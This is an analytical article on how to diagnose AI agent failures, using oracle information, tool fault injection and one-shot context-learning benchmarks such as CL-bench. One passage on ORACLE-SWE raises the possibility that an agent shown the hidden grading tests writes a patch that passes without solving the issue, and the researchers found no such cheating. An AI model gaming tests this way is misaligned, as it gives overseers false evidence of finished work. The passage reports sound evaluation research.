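| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
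| MathChat, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The correction clearly helped in the first four set-ups but not in the last three. The corrected errors had originally been labelled as not deciding the outcome, so the large gains are good evidence that readers misjudge which errors matter. However, the gains may be overstated, because a strong model that corrects one step of a multiple-choice question might give away part of the answer.

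The fifth row is also relevant to studies that report only how many failures they repaired. *DoVer* (2025) tests explanations of a failure by editing the run and continuing it. This recovered 18% to 28% of failed runs on web and general assistant tasks, and 49% on the same school mathematics benchmark, using the software framework to which MathChat belongs. Huang and colleagues recovered 42.1% of failures on that benchmark without correcting anything. The underlying models may have differed, but a second attempt alone could account for much of the 49%.

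*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a narrower test that comes closer to separating retrieval from context use. The tester keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits only the context the model sees at that point, and samples the next action several times with and without the edit. In the headphones example, the tester could delete the outdated help page from the context at step 5. The tester would also have to delete the model's own remark that the return period has passed, since the model might just repeat it.

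If the model still refuses the refund with only the correct policy in its prompt, the second search can't fully explain the refusal, and the failure lies in how the model uses the policy. If it now approves the refund, the deleted text caused the refusal, and the tester can restore the page and the remark separately to see which one was responsible. This test needs only the logged prompt. A full rerun requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is usually impossible with a live website or a real payment system.

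## What is learned by supplying correct information or breaking a tool?

Correcting a step shows what would have made one run succeed. To find out what limits an agent across a whole benchmark, a tester can change one input on every task, keep the model, harness and grader the same, and compare solve rates. For the refund agent, the tester could put the page on faulty goods into the first prompt and count how many more customers get the right refund. Correct intermediate information like this, taken from the known solution, is called oracle information.

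Under the simple formula, solve rate = R × L × A, supplying the policy sets retrieval (R) to 1, so the solve rate rises by (1 − R) × L × A to L × A. Dividing the old solve rate by the new one gives R. For the imaginary agent B, whose solve rate would rise from 0.36 to 0.72, the result is 0.5, its true retrieval rate. This calculation works only if the supplied text changes nothing except whether the agent has the information.

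### The right files in the prompt

Jimenez and colleagues made this comparison in the first SWE-bench experiments, in 2023. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of tasks when BM25 keyword search chose the files in its prompt, and 4.8% when the prompt contained exactly the files that the programmers' fix had changed. The rate reached 5.9% when the prompt showed only the edited lines of those files and 15 lines on either side. Poor search therefore more than halved Claude 2's solve rate, but the model still failed about 95% of the tasks when it had the right files.

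The experiments also varied how much code the search could put into the prompt, which allows a rough check of the formula. If Claude 2 could solve a task only when all the right files were in its prompt, its solve rate should be 4.8% times the share of tasks where the search found them all.

| Limit on retrieved code (tokens) | Tasks with all the right files | Predicted solve rate | Actual solve rate |
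|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 26.1% | 1.3% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 39.8% | 1.9% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 45.9% | 2.2% | 1.22% |

The prediction matches the actual rate in the middle row, but probably by luck, because the actual rate moves in the opposite direction from the prediction. Claude 2 did worse with longer prompts, which contained more of the right files but also more irrelevant code. Switching from search results to the correct files therefore both added missing code and removed distracting code.

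SWE-Llama's results changed even more. The larger version resolved 4.0% of the 2,294 issues when given the correct files and 0.7% when given files found by keyword search. But Jimenez and colleagues had trained it on prompts that contained only files to be edited, so it had learned to edit every file it saw. Some of the difference therefore comes from its training, and a better search tool would not necessarily remove that part.

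### Five kinds of information about a bug

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agents that can search a repository and run code. They added five kinds of information, which they call signals, to the first prompt of the SWE-agent harness.

| Signal | What the agent receives | How the researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | The tests that the fix must make pass, and the command to run them | From the benchmark's hidden tests |
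| Regression test | A list of tests that must keep passing, and the command to run them | From the benchmark's grading data |
| Edit location | The files, functions and lines to change | From the programmers' patch |
| Execution context | The chain of function calls around the fault, with the code near each call | By running the reproduction tests on the unfixed program |
| API usage | The functions the fix should call, with their arguments and definitions | From new or changed calls in the programmers' patch |

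Execution context normally comes from the error trace that a program prints when it crashes. In many failing tests, the program gives the wrong result without crashing. For these tests, Li and colleagues inserted a recorder at the edit location to capture the chain of calls.

The experiment tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and the Python and Go parts of SWE-bench Pro. It also tested the much older GPT-4o, but only on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent had up to 120 steps, and the researchers ran each condition three times. The table shows the solve rate without help and how many percentage points each signal added.

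| Kind of task | No signal | Regression test | Edit location | API usage | Execution context | Reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix (820 tasks) | 23.2% | +6.0 | +13.9 | +14.5 | +16.6 | +44.1 |
| New feature (302) | 13.3% | +2.3 | +8.3 | +7.9 | +9.3 | +46.2 |
| Refactoring (121) | 28.4% | +1.5 | +10.6 | +21.6 | +12.5 | +42.0 |

With all five signals, the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks in every combination of model and benchmark tested. Reproduction tests always helped most and regression tests least. The order of the other three is less consistent than Li and colleagues suggest. For example, API usage helped far more than execution context in refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

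Supplying API usage information helped less on SWE-bench Verified, where many functions come from popular libraries such as Django. Li and colleagues think the models already knew these functions from training. A small gain may therefore mean that the model didn't need the information, and it doesn't show that the agent would have found it.

The researchers also had agents look for the same signals themselves. The agents found 74.9% of the files to edit but only 48.2% of the lines, and named 41.9% of the functions that the fix should call. The most valuable signal was a test that reproduced the problem, and agents wrote one that fully did so in 20.5% of cases. In another 55.5%, the test missed some of the situations that the official tests covered.

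Imperfect signals still helped, mainly when a stronger model gathered them. The stronger model spent 50 steps gathering one signal, and a weaker model had 70 steps to fix the bug. Reproduction tests raised the weaker model's solve rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, and edit locations raised it by 6 to 12. When the weaker model also gathered the signal, the gain was at most 4 points. However, writing a good test requires understanding much of the problem, so the stronger model was contributing more than better retrieval.

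### What a reproduction test tells the agent

The official reproduction tests are part of the grader, so an agent that has them could write a patch that passes without solving the problem. Li and colleagues inspected 50 patches by hand, had GPT-5 judge the rest, and found no cheating. When they replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of what the software should do, the contribution of the tests fell by only 4%, which suggests that the tests help mainly by making the task clear.

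That fits OpenAI's audits, in which many hidden tests required details missing from the task description. An agent that sees the test for `get_annotation` learns the name its function must have, which no search of the repository would reveal. A summary written from the hidden tests can reveal the same kind of detail. Using a summary rules out a benefit from copying the test code, but it doesn't show that a capable agent could have worked out the requirements alone.

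The stronger models' tests are better evidence on that point. Those models never saw the official tests, so some of the missing requirements must have been possible to infer. But an agent with a test can also run it after every attempt and correct its mistakes, so the gain of more than 40 points comes from both a clearer task and feedback, and is not a measure of retrieval.

### Why the gains do not add up

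Adding the five separate gains for bug fixes to the original 23.2% would give a solve rate of 118%, so some of the signals evidently provide overlapping information. A chain of function calls usually leads to the place that needs changing, so an agent that has it gains little from the edit location. GPT-5 solved 31.7% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro with execution context alone and 34.1% with both execution context and the edit location.

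Other combinations of signals are more useful. On the same tasks, GPT-5 solved 56.8% when given reproduction and regression tests, but 80.0% when given reproduction tests and edit locations. Li and colleagues explain that the test results help the model work out what to change at the right location.

The simple formula also produces gains of this second kind. Suppose an agent retrieves the right information half the time, uses it correctly half the time and never fails to act on it. Its solve rate is 25%. Perfect retrieval would add 25 points, and so would perfect context learning, but both together would add 75. Retrieval therefore doesn't account for a fixed number of the agent's failures.

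### Search in a fixed collection

This experiment is hard to run on the open web, where pages change and nobody knows everything a search engine could have returned. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 830 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and built a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Each question has on average about six documents containing evidence for the answer, which student annotators checked, and 76 likely to mislead a search.

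The researchers could then change only the search tool. One version used BM25, and the other used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that compares the meaning of texts. In a third condition, two of the language models received all the evidence documents directly.

| Correct answers (%) | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | Not reported |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | Not reported |
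| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

Dividing GPT-4.1's score with each search tool by its score with the evidence supplied gives estimated retrieval rates of 16% and 38%. It actually found 16% and 37% of the evidence documents. We shouldn't read too much into the match, since a question can require several documents or only one, but missing evidence probably caused most of GPT-4.1's failures.

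Qwen3-32B scored 25 points below GPT-4.1 with the better search tool, but only 10 points below when both were given the evidence. More than half of the remaining gap came from questions whose documents did not fit into Qwen's context window. Qwen usually searched once per question or not at all, while GPT-4.1 searched about nine times. Qwen's main weakness was therefore its use of the search tool, which the ordinary scores could not have shown.

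Retrieval depends on the model as well as the tool. When given the whole question as its query, BM25 returned only 1.2% of the evidence documents among its top five results. Using the same tool, GPT-5 found 61.7% of them by searching about 23 times per question, while GPT-4.1 found 16.4%.

However, the increase from 35.4% to 93.5% includes the benefits of reading full documents and avoiding misleading ones, as well as finding the right ones. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, this cut off the answer in every document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The supplied evidence also excluded the misleading documents.

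Researchers still use the collection. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on it and on a separate collection of 553 million web documents, using the same questions.

### Removing the customer or supplying the plan

An agent may know how to solve a problem but fail to get the necessary help from the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 114 technical support tasks for a phone company. For example, a customer might have no mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode. Another language model plays the customer, who has to check the phone and change its settings when the agent asks.

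The researchers compared this default setting with two others. In one, they removed the customer, gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. In the other, they kept the customer but gave the agent the full list of actions that would solve the problem, including those the customer had to take.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default setting and o4-mini solved 42%. Without the customer, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini scored 25 points higher. The supplied plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a major obstacle for these agents, separate from working out the solution.

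The 18- and 25-point differences probably overstate how much having to communicate lowers performance. The written summary also made the task clearer by stating what would count as success. And the simulated customer sometimes makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes made the task impossible in 3 of the 50 conversations that annotators checked.

Correct information can even hurt performance. A more detailed guide to solving each kind of problem slightly improved scores in the default setting and when the customer was removed. But it lowered both models' scores when they already had the plan, perhaps because they then had two sets of instructions to reconcile.

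### Why a gain is usually an upper bound

Oracle information often does more for an agent than better retrieval would. It may reveal part of the answer, as the reproduction tests do. It can also leave the agent more tokens and time for the rest of the task. SWE-agent read an average of 4 files per task when given the edit locations and 8 when not. *Loc2Repair* (2026) reports that giving repair agents the correct files saved an average of 154 seconds and about 38,000 tokens per task. The time saved might be enough for an agent to succeed when it would otherwise have run out of time.

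How the tester presents the information also matters. Li et al. told the agent that a colleague had already found every location to edit, and that it must edit all of them and nothing else. A search tool would return some wrong locations and miss some right ones, and the agent would have to decide which results to trust.

In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how to control for some of these effects. They first gave three program repair systems the exact lines to change, but not the fix. The number of solved tasks, out of 300, rose from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117. These are net gains, because the systems also failed some tasks they had solved before.

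Two of the systems then received further evidence about the bug. The controls were meaningless filler and real evidence about a different issue in the same project, each as long as the relevant evidence. In most cases, the relevant evidence led to more solved tasks than the controls did. Because the lengths were the same, the content must have mattered.

Improving a real search tool also produces a smaller gain than most of these. Supplying the exact lines raised the three systems' solve rates by 6 to 14 percentage points. When *IssueExec* (2026) replaced only the search step of one of these systems, Agentless, with a better one, its solve rate on the same 300 tasks rose from 32.0% to 37.7%.

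An agent's score when given the correct files is not always an upper bound. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the files a programmer edited may not include all the code needed to understand the change, so a very good search tool could provide something more useful. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a test on crashes in the Linux kernel, giving an agent the correct files lowered the share of crashes it stopped from 75.0% to 69.4%, but raised the share of patches equivalent to the developers' own fix from 15.3% to 17.2%. The files seem to have led the agent to write fewer patches that merely suppressed the crash, which the first measure counts as successes.

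When a tester supplies the correct information, the remaining failures are easier to interpret than the gains. On *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for mobile apps, models that received the correct files solved at most 5.69% of the tasks. They usually edited the right file when only one needed changing, but their patches still failed the tests. Finding the files therefore could not have been the main obstacle, but it is unclear whether the models misunderstood the code, wrote poor fixes or faced unfair tests.

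### Breaking a tool on purpose

A tester can also make one part of the system worse, for example by making a tool fail at a chosen time and in a chosen way. The tester then doesn't have to guess from the transcript what went wrong first, and can observe how the agent responds.

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning tasks such as filling the gaps in a course timetable. Each gap has 25 candidate courses, and the finished timetable must satisfy overall limits, for example on price. The tools read from fixed files, so network faults don't normally affect them. In one experiment, the researchers rejected each tool call with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%. The scores of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell as the failure rate rose, especially on tasks with many gaps and many misleading candidates.

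This model takes about 156 steps per task on average, so a 10% failure rate would interrupt a typical run about 16 times. The correct timetable stays the same and the agent can repeat a rejected call, so the lower scores reflect how well it copes with interruptions and don't show that it is worse at choosing courses. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, and the random rejections don't measure how often tools fail in normal use.

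Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced one fault per run and measured separately whether the agent noticed it, changed its plan and still reached the right result. Six models attempted 24 tasks involving travel bookings, file systems and other simulated services. Three of the four types of fault, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input, produced an error message. The fourth was silent, because the tool appeared to work but returned a false value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

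A silent fault in the refund example might change the 60-day limit to 36 days. The agent would then see no error message and would refuse the customer's request on day 41. It could catch the mistake only by comparing the limit with something else it knew, such as the 30-day limit for ordinary returns or another page about faulty items.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool worked properly, which is closer to the silent-fault rate than it should be. An instruction to check every tool result made no clear difference for the two models that Kraishan tested with it. A language model judged from the agents' messages whether they had noticed a fault, so an agent that became suspicious but didn't write about it would count as having missed the fault.

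To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether the simulated services ended in the same state as in a run without a fault. The comparison requires a control, because two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model matched only 63.3% of the time.

| Fault | Noticed | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
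| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| False value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The agents noticed it as often as they noticed a timeout, so the lower recovery rate must come from what happened afterwards. A success rate alone would have shown that the missing tool was harmful, but not that the agents had recognised the problem. It would also have made the false values look almost harmless. The recovery measure covers only the state of the services, so an agent could give the customer false information and still count as having recovered.

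## How do one-shot tests isolate context learning?

In a one-shot test, the model gets all the information it needs in one prompt and answers once. By contrast, supplying the right file or breaking a tool changes only one part of an agent's run, so the model still works through many steps and its harness still controls what stays in the prompt. In the formula solve rate = R × L × A, a one-shot test sets retrieval (R) to 1 and reduces action (A) to writing down an answer, so the score should be much closer to L, the rate of successful context learning.

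Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University have built two benchmarks this way. CL-bench appeared in February 2026 and mostly uses professional and technical material. CL-bench Life followed in April and uses chats, notes and records from everyday life. Dou and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard to choose and organise what goes into a model's context, but have mostly overlooked whether the model can learn from it.

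*CL-bench Life* compares a one-shot test to the final step of an agent's work. The comparison is slightly simplified, because an agent also has to learn from its context in earlier steps, such as when it uses one document to decide what to search for next.

### Patterns, facts, instructions and rules

Older benchmarks already test three abilities that are easy to confuse with context learning. The refund policy shows how they differ.

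| Ability | What the tester might ask | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a pattern from examples | Label a customer's message as "refund" or "exchange", after seeing three labelled messages | Work out what kind of answer the tester wants |
| Finding a fact in a long text | How many days do customers have to return faulty goods? | Locate one line and repeat it |
| Following instructions | Reply in under 50 words, without apologising | Keep to limits on the form of the answer |
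| Context learning | What does the shop owe for headphones that failed within 41 days? | Learn the policy's rules and work out which of them apply |

In the first case, the model usually has the skill already and learns only what the tester wants. According to Dou and colleagues, context learning differs in that the model applies its existing reasoning ability to new knowledge.

Learning from context takes more than finding a fact. A model could locate the 60-day limit in a long document and still refund the shipping by mistake. Dou and colleagues regard instructions as only one kind of knowledge that a context can contain, along with professional knowledge, procedures and regularities in data.

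In practice, context learning overlaps with long-context reasoning and instruction following. A typical CL-bench task requires the model to find the relevant passages in about 10,000 tokens of text and follow rules about how to answer. Dou and colleagues call these two abilities necessary but not sufficient for context learning. They point to GPT-5.2, which scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1 and, in the failures they read, often lost track of a long argument or broke a stated constraint. But they don't compare the models' CL-bench scores with their scores on long-text or instruction benchmarks, which would test more directly whether the abilities differ.

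Some tasks are closer to fact-finding than the definition suggests. In one, the model is given a scientific article about the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in electronics, and must set the starting values for a simulation that begins in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking met all 14 rubrics. It took the extractable resource (609,592 tons) and annual recycling (69 tons) from tables, and annual production (450 tons) from the abstract. It assumed that demand equalled production plus recycling, or 519 tons a year, and stated this assumption. Choosing the right numbers took some judgement, but the model did not have to learn much that it could apply to another case.

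### How CL-bench makes knowledge new

CL-bench has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria such as whether the answer gives a particular figure. Experts in each field wrote or assembled a context, then designed tasks that depend on it, then wrote the rubrics. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours on average. A context has between one and 12 tasks, and a task has about 17 rubrics on average. A language model checks each answer against the task's rubrics, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them.

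| Category | Contexts | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 190 | 663 | 8,300 | Decide a case under an invented country's laws |
| Rule system application | 140 | 566 | 12,200 | Analyse a position in a new game |
| Procedural task execution | 100 | 471 | 8,500 | Solve a fault with the help of a product manual |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 70 | 199 | 16,700 | Work out a law from experimental data |

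The longest input has 65,000 tokens, which would have fitted into Claude 2's context window in 2023. A model therefore receives all the material, so its failures can't be due to a harness dropping part of it.

The experts used three methods to stop models from relying on what they learned in training. One was to invent some of the material, including a legal system with its own precedents and a programming language with its own syntax. This protects best against memorised answers, although an invented legal system probably resembles real ones enough for general legal knowledge to help.

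CL-bench also includes altered versions of real material, such as a changed historical event, mathematical definition or technical specification. A model that ignores the context will tend to give the original version, which makes the mistake easy to recognise. Fouilhé and colleagues used the same idea when they told models that London was the capital of Poland, but a CL-bench context can develop the change over many pages.

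The remaining contexts use niche or very recent material, such as new research findings, newly released product manuals and knowledge from narrow professions. This material is probably the closest to what an agent meets at work. Using it is also the least durable method, because it won't be new to later models that have trained on it.

Dou and colleagues report scores by category, not by method, so readers can't tell whether models do worse when the context contradicts what they learned in training. The novelty also varies from task to task. One context is Ontario's regulation on lifts, escalators and similar devices, and the user asks which corporation the regulation repeatedly mentions. One rubric requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. Models may well have seen both answers in training.

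### Chats, notes and activity logs

*CL-bench Life* contains 405 tasks, each with its own context, and 5,348 rubrics. The tasks fall into three categories of 135:

- Communication and social interactions: private chats, group chats and meetings, and public discussions such as forum threads.
- Fragmented information and revisions: personal notes, scattered public information such as news snippets, and the edit histories of documents.
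- Behavioural records and activity trails: game logs, everyday records such as bank transactions, and long-term records of exercise, health or study.

Contexts in the first two categories average about 13,000 tokens. Those in the third average 32,500, and the longest has 170,800.

Contexts in *CL-bench Life* seldom contain a system of rules to learn. In one task, a book club plans a "fancy" November dinner over a long group chat in which the date and venue change and the members' wishes conflict. The model has to work out the final plan, who is likely to attend, who organised the dinner, and whether the plan suits what the group said it wanted. This information is new to the model, but it concerns one evening and a few people. The benchmark therefore tests a somewhat different ability from CL-bench, closer to piecing together a situation than to learning and applying a rule.

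Another task shows how exact the answers have to be. A user has lost income because of an injury and is planning to move. She gives the model four months of bank statements and asks for the largest recurring drain on her savings. She wants three to five transactions as evidence, a total for each month and for the whole period, and a comparison with her savings goal for March. She also tells the model not to speculate.

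GPT-5.4 correctly picked out convenience stores, ignoring distractions such as gambling and subscriptions, and found the savings goal. But all its monthly totals were wrong, partly because it counted withdrawals from cash machines inside the stores as spending there. The rubrics allowed for that interpretation and gave the matching totals, but GPT-5.4's figures didn't match those either. It also added guesses about the user's habits. Failed retrieval can't explain any of these errors, since every transaction was in the prompt. The wrong totals might reflect a misunderstanding of the statements or poor arithmetic, which a calculator or spreadsheet might have prevented.

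Annotators spent about 13 hours on each context and its task. They used private sources, public sources and newly written material, and removed sensitive information. The Tencent and Fudan team withholds further construction details, citing policy restrictions, so outsiders can't judge how many of the "real-life" records are drawn from real people's lives.

### Earlier turns, one answer

Many of the prompts contain a conversation already under way. In CL-bench, 51.1% of tasks belong to a sequence in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. In CL-bench Life, 59.8% of tasks include previous exchanges between the user and an assistant.

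The tests are still one-shot because the model writes only the last reply. In the data that Dou and colleagues published, each CL-bench item is a list of messages, which can include general instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier answers. The tester sends the list to the model, and the grader scores its one answer. In the refund example, the list might include an exchange about another parcel before the customer asks about the headphones again.

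The experts designed later tasks to build on the standard solutions of earlier ones. A model that would have failed the first task can therefore still pass the second, much as an agent can when a tester gives it the correct file. This keeps an early mistake from spreading the way one did for the agent that built a whole website in the wrong folder. It also means the score doesn't measure how well a model would recover from its own mistakes.

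In a one-shot test, the model can still reason at length before it answers, but the grader reads only the final answer. On CL-bench, raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its solve rate only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### A drone delivery

Dou and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a fictional company, SkyNet Logistics, which delivers goods by drone. The context is the manual for the company's software, which explains how to log in and lists the functions for navigation, load handling and safety. One of the safety functions, `Safety_request_airspace()`, is mandatory because a flight is not legal without it.

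The model acts as the drone operators' assistant. Its instructions are to turn their requests into pseudocode (a structured outline of a program) and explain its choices. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only functions from the manual.

An operator then asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998, in gusting wind. The operator also insists on skipping the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, which isn't in the manual. A good answer would refuse to use that function and set out a complete, legal flight for D-998 to Sector 4, including the airspace request.

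Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four rubrics. It noticed that `force_launch_override()` was not in the manual and refused to use it. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned ERR-1002, apparently a related error code. The alternative also didn't specify drone D-998 or Sector 4, so an operator couldn't have used it as written.

The missing airspace request is better evidence of a failure in context learning than the missing drone number and destination. The operator never mentioned airspace, so the model had to learn from the manual that every legal flight needs the request and then apply this rule without a reminder. The drone's number and the destination were in the operator's own message, so leaving them out looks more like carelessness with that message.

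In an agent's run, the airspace request could also be missing because the agent never opened the safety chapter or because its harness dropped the chapter. The one-shot test rules out both explanations by putting the chapter in the prompt, but the model could still have overlooked the passage there. Dou and colleagues describe the failure as difficulty retrieving relevant content from the context.

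### What the no-context control proves

A high score would be weak evidence of context learning if the model could have answered without the context. To check this, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen CL-bench tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1, the best model in their comparison, which solved 0.9% of them. *CL-bench Life* repeated the test with GPT-5.4, leaving only the user's final question, and the solve rate fell from 19.3% to 1.7%.

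| GPT-5.4 on *CL-bench Life* | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and social interactions | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| Fragmented information and revisions | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Behavioural records and activity trails | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| All tasks | 19.3% | 1.7% |

These results show that when a model solves a task on either benchmark, it has almost always used something in the context. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with the context, so the model's weights alone can account for only about 4% of its successes. For GPT-5.4 on *CL-bench Life*, the figure is about 9%.

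A control that removes all the context doesn't show that the model needed a new rule from it. Suppose a tester removed both the shop's policy and the customer's order from the refund prompt. No model could then arrive at $80, even if it had memorised the policy, because the price of the headphones would be missing. A more revealing control would remove only the policy. A model that still answered correctly would be relying on general knowledge about shops.

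The no-context control is less informative for most of *CL-bench Life*. A model can't add up a stranger's spending without her bank statements, so we would expect a score near zero whether or not the task involves any learning. The control is more informative for CL-bench's altered and niche material, where a model could plausibly have known the answer.

The no-context control can also miss partial knowledge. An answer has to meet every rubric, so a model that knew nine-tenths of a niche subject from its training would still fail without the context if it lacked one detail. With the context, it would need to learn only that detail, and the benchmark would count the whole task as a success.

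The control shows that GPT-5.1's successes depended on the context, but it doesn't show why the model failed the other 76% of the tasks when it had the context. It also covers only one model. Later models may have trained on the niche material or on CL-bench itself, which is public, so testers would have to repeat the control for each new model.

### The first results

Dou and colleagues tested ten models with reasoning switched on and averaged the results of three attempts at each task. In February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of CL-bench, and the mean across the ten models was 17.2%. The table shows five of them.

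| Tasks solved (%) | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 17.2 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 11.8 |

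Every model did worst in the last category. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the need for induction. The first three categories give the model rules to apply, while the last requires it to discover a regularity in data or reason inside a simulated environment.

The gap of about six points is clear, but the explanation fits the details less well. Working out a law from experimental data is perhaps the purest case of induction in the benchmark, and GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 26.9%, more than either model solved overall. Lower scores on observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and in simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%, brought down the category's average. The gallium task belongs to this last group, and it required hardly any induction. The category also has the longest inputs, which may partly explain the low scores.

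In one of the observational tasks, the model is given an electron's position in a magnetic field at a series of times and has to find the angle at which it entered the field. From the first two rows of data, the model can calculate that the electron moves at about 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it. The angle is the arctangent of 4.54/8.91, or 27.0°. GPT-5.2 found the correct angle, using physics it must have learned in training, but failed the task because it didn't justify the assumed direction of the field or state the units of the coordinates. A failure like this lowers the discovery score even though it doesn't show any difficulty with induction.

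Scores also vary widely among tasks that state their rules. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. This gap is larger than the gap between induction and deduction, so the kind of rule seems to matter at least as much as whether the model has to discover it.

On *CL-bench Life*, ten newer models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average in April 2026, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%.

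| Tasks solved (%) | All tasks | Communication | Fragmented information | Behavioural records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Hy3 preview | 15.7 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mean of all ten | 13.8 | 16.2 | 12.0 | 13.1 |

Here too, the category scores hide larger differences between groups of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.1% of the tasks based on game logs but only 5.2% of those based on people's own records of their exercise, health or study, although both count as behavioural records. One task based on personal records requires the model to compare workouts from before and after an injury, infer which muscles suffered most, and tell a real recovery from a plateau. The model has to work out such trends from the training diary,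 whereas the important events in a game log are usually named. Each group has only 45 tasks, so small differences between models within a group mean little.

Tencent makes one of the models in each comparison: HY 2.0 on CL-bench and Hy3 preview on CL-bench Life. Dou and colleagues say they completed the CL-bench data after HY 2.0's release, so the model can't have trained on that data. Neither Tencent model came first.

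It is hard to say how bad a score of 20% is, because Dou and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on CL-bench. The experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study the context, which would be fair but expensive.

### Newer scores

Both sets of results date from early 2026. In May 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, reported that GPT-5.4 had taken the lead on CL-bench with 27.9%, at a higher reasoning setting than in the *CL-bench Life* table. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 entries with 20.8%, compared with 16.9% on *CL-bench Life* at the same setting, which suggests the everyday material is somewhat harder, at least for this model.

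Machine Heart's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that twelve models averaged 14.5% on *CL-bench Life* and that the best, GPT-5.5, scored 22.2%. Epoch AI also tracks CL-bench, but its chart is not an independent check because it uses figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

These scores don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the two leading models in November's ShellBench comparison, and current models may well do better. *CLBench-V*, a July 2026 benchmark with 3,443 items, extends the design to contexts that include images. The best of six models scored 0.28 overall.

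## Does a one-shot score measure context learning alone?

Even without search, tool calls or memory management, a one-shot score depends on the scoring rule, the grader's accuracy, the model's general reasoning and how the tester prompts it.

### Every rubric or nothing

CL-bench and *CL-bench Life* count a task as solved only if the answer meets every rubric. Suppose a task has m rubrics and the model has the same chance p of meeting each one, independently of the others. Then:

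chance of solving the task = p^m

CL-bench tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average. A model that meets each rubric 90% of the time would solve about 17% of such tasks (0.9^16.6). At 95% per rubric, it would solve about 43%, so a modest improvement in the answers can more than double the solve rate.

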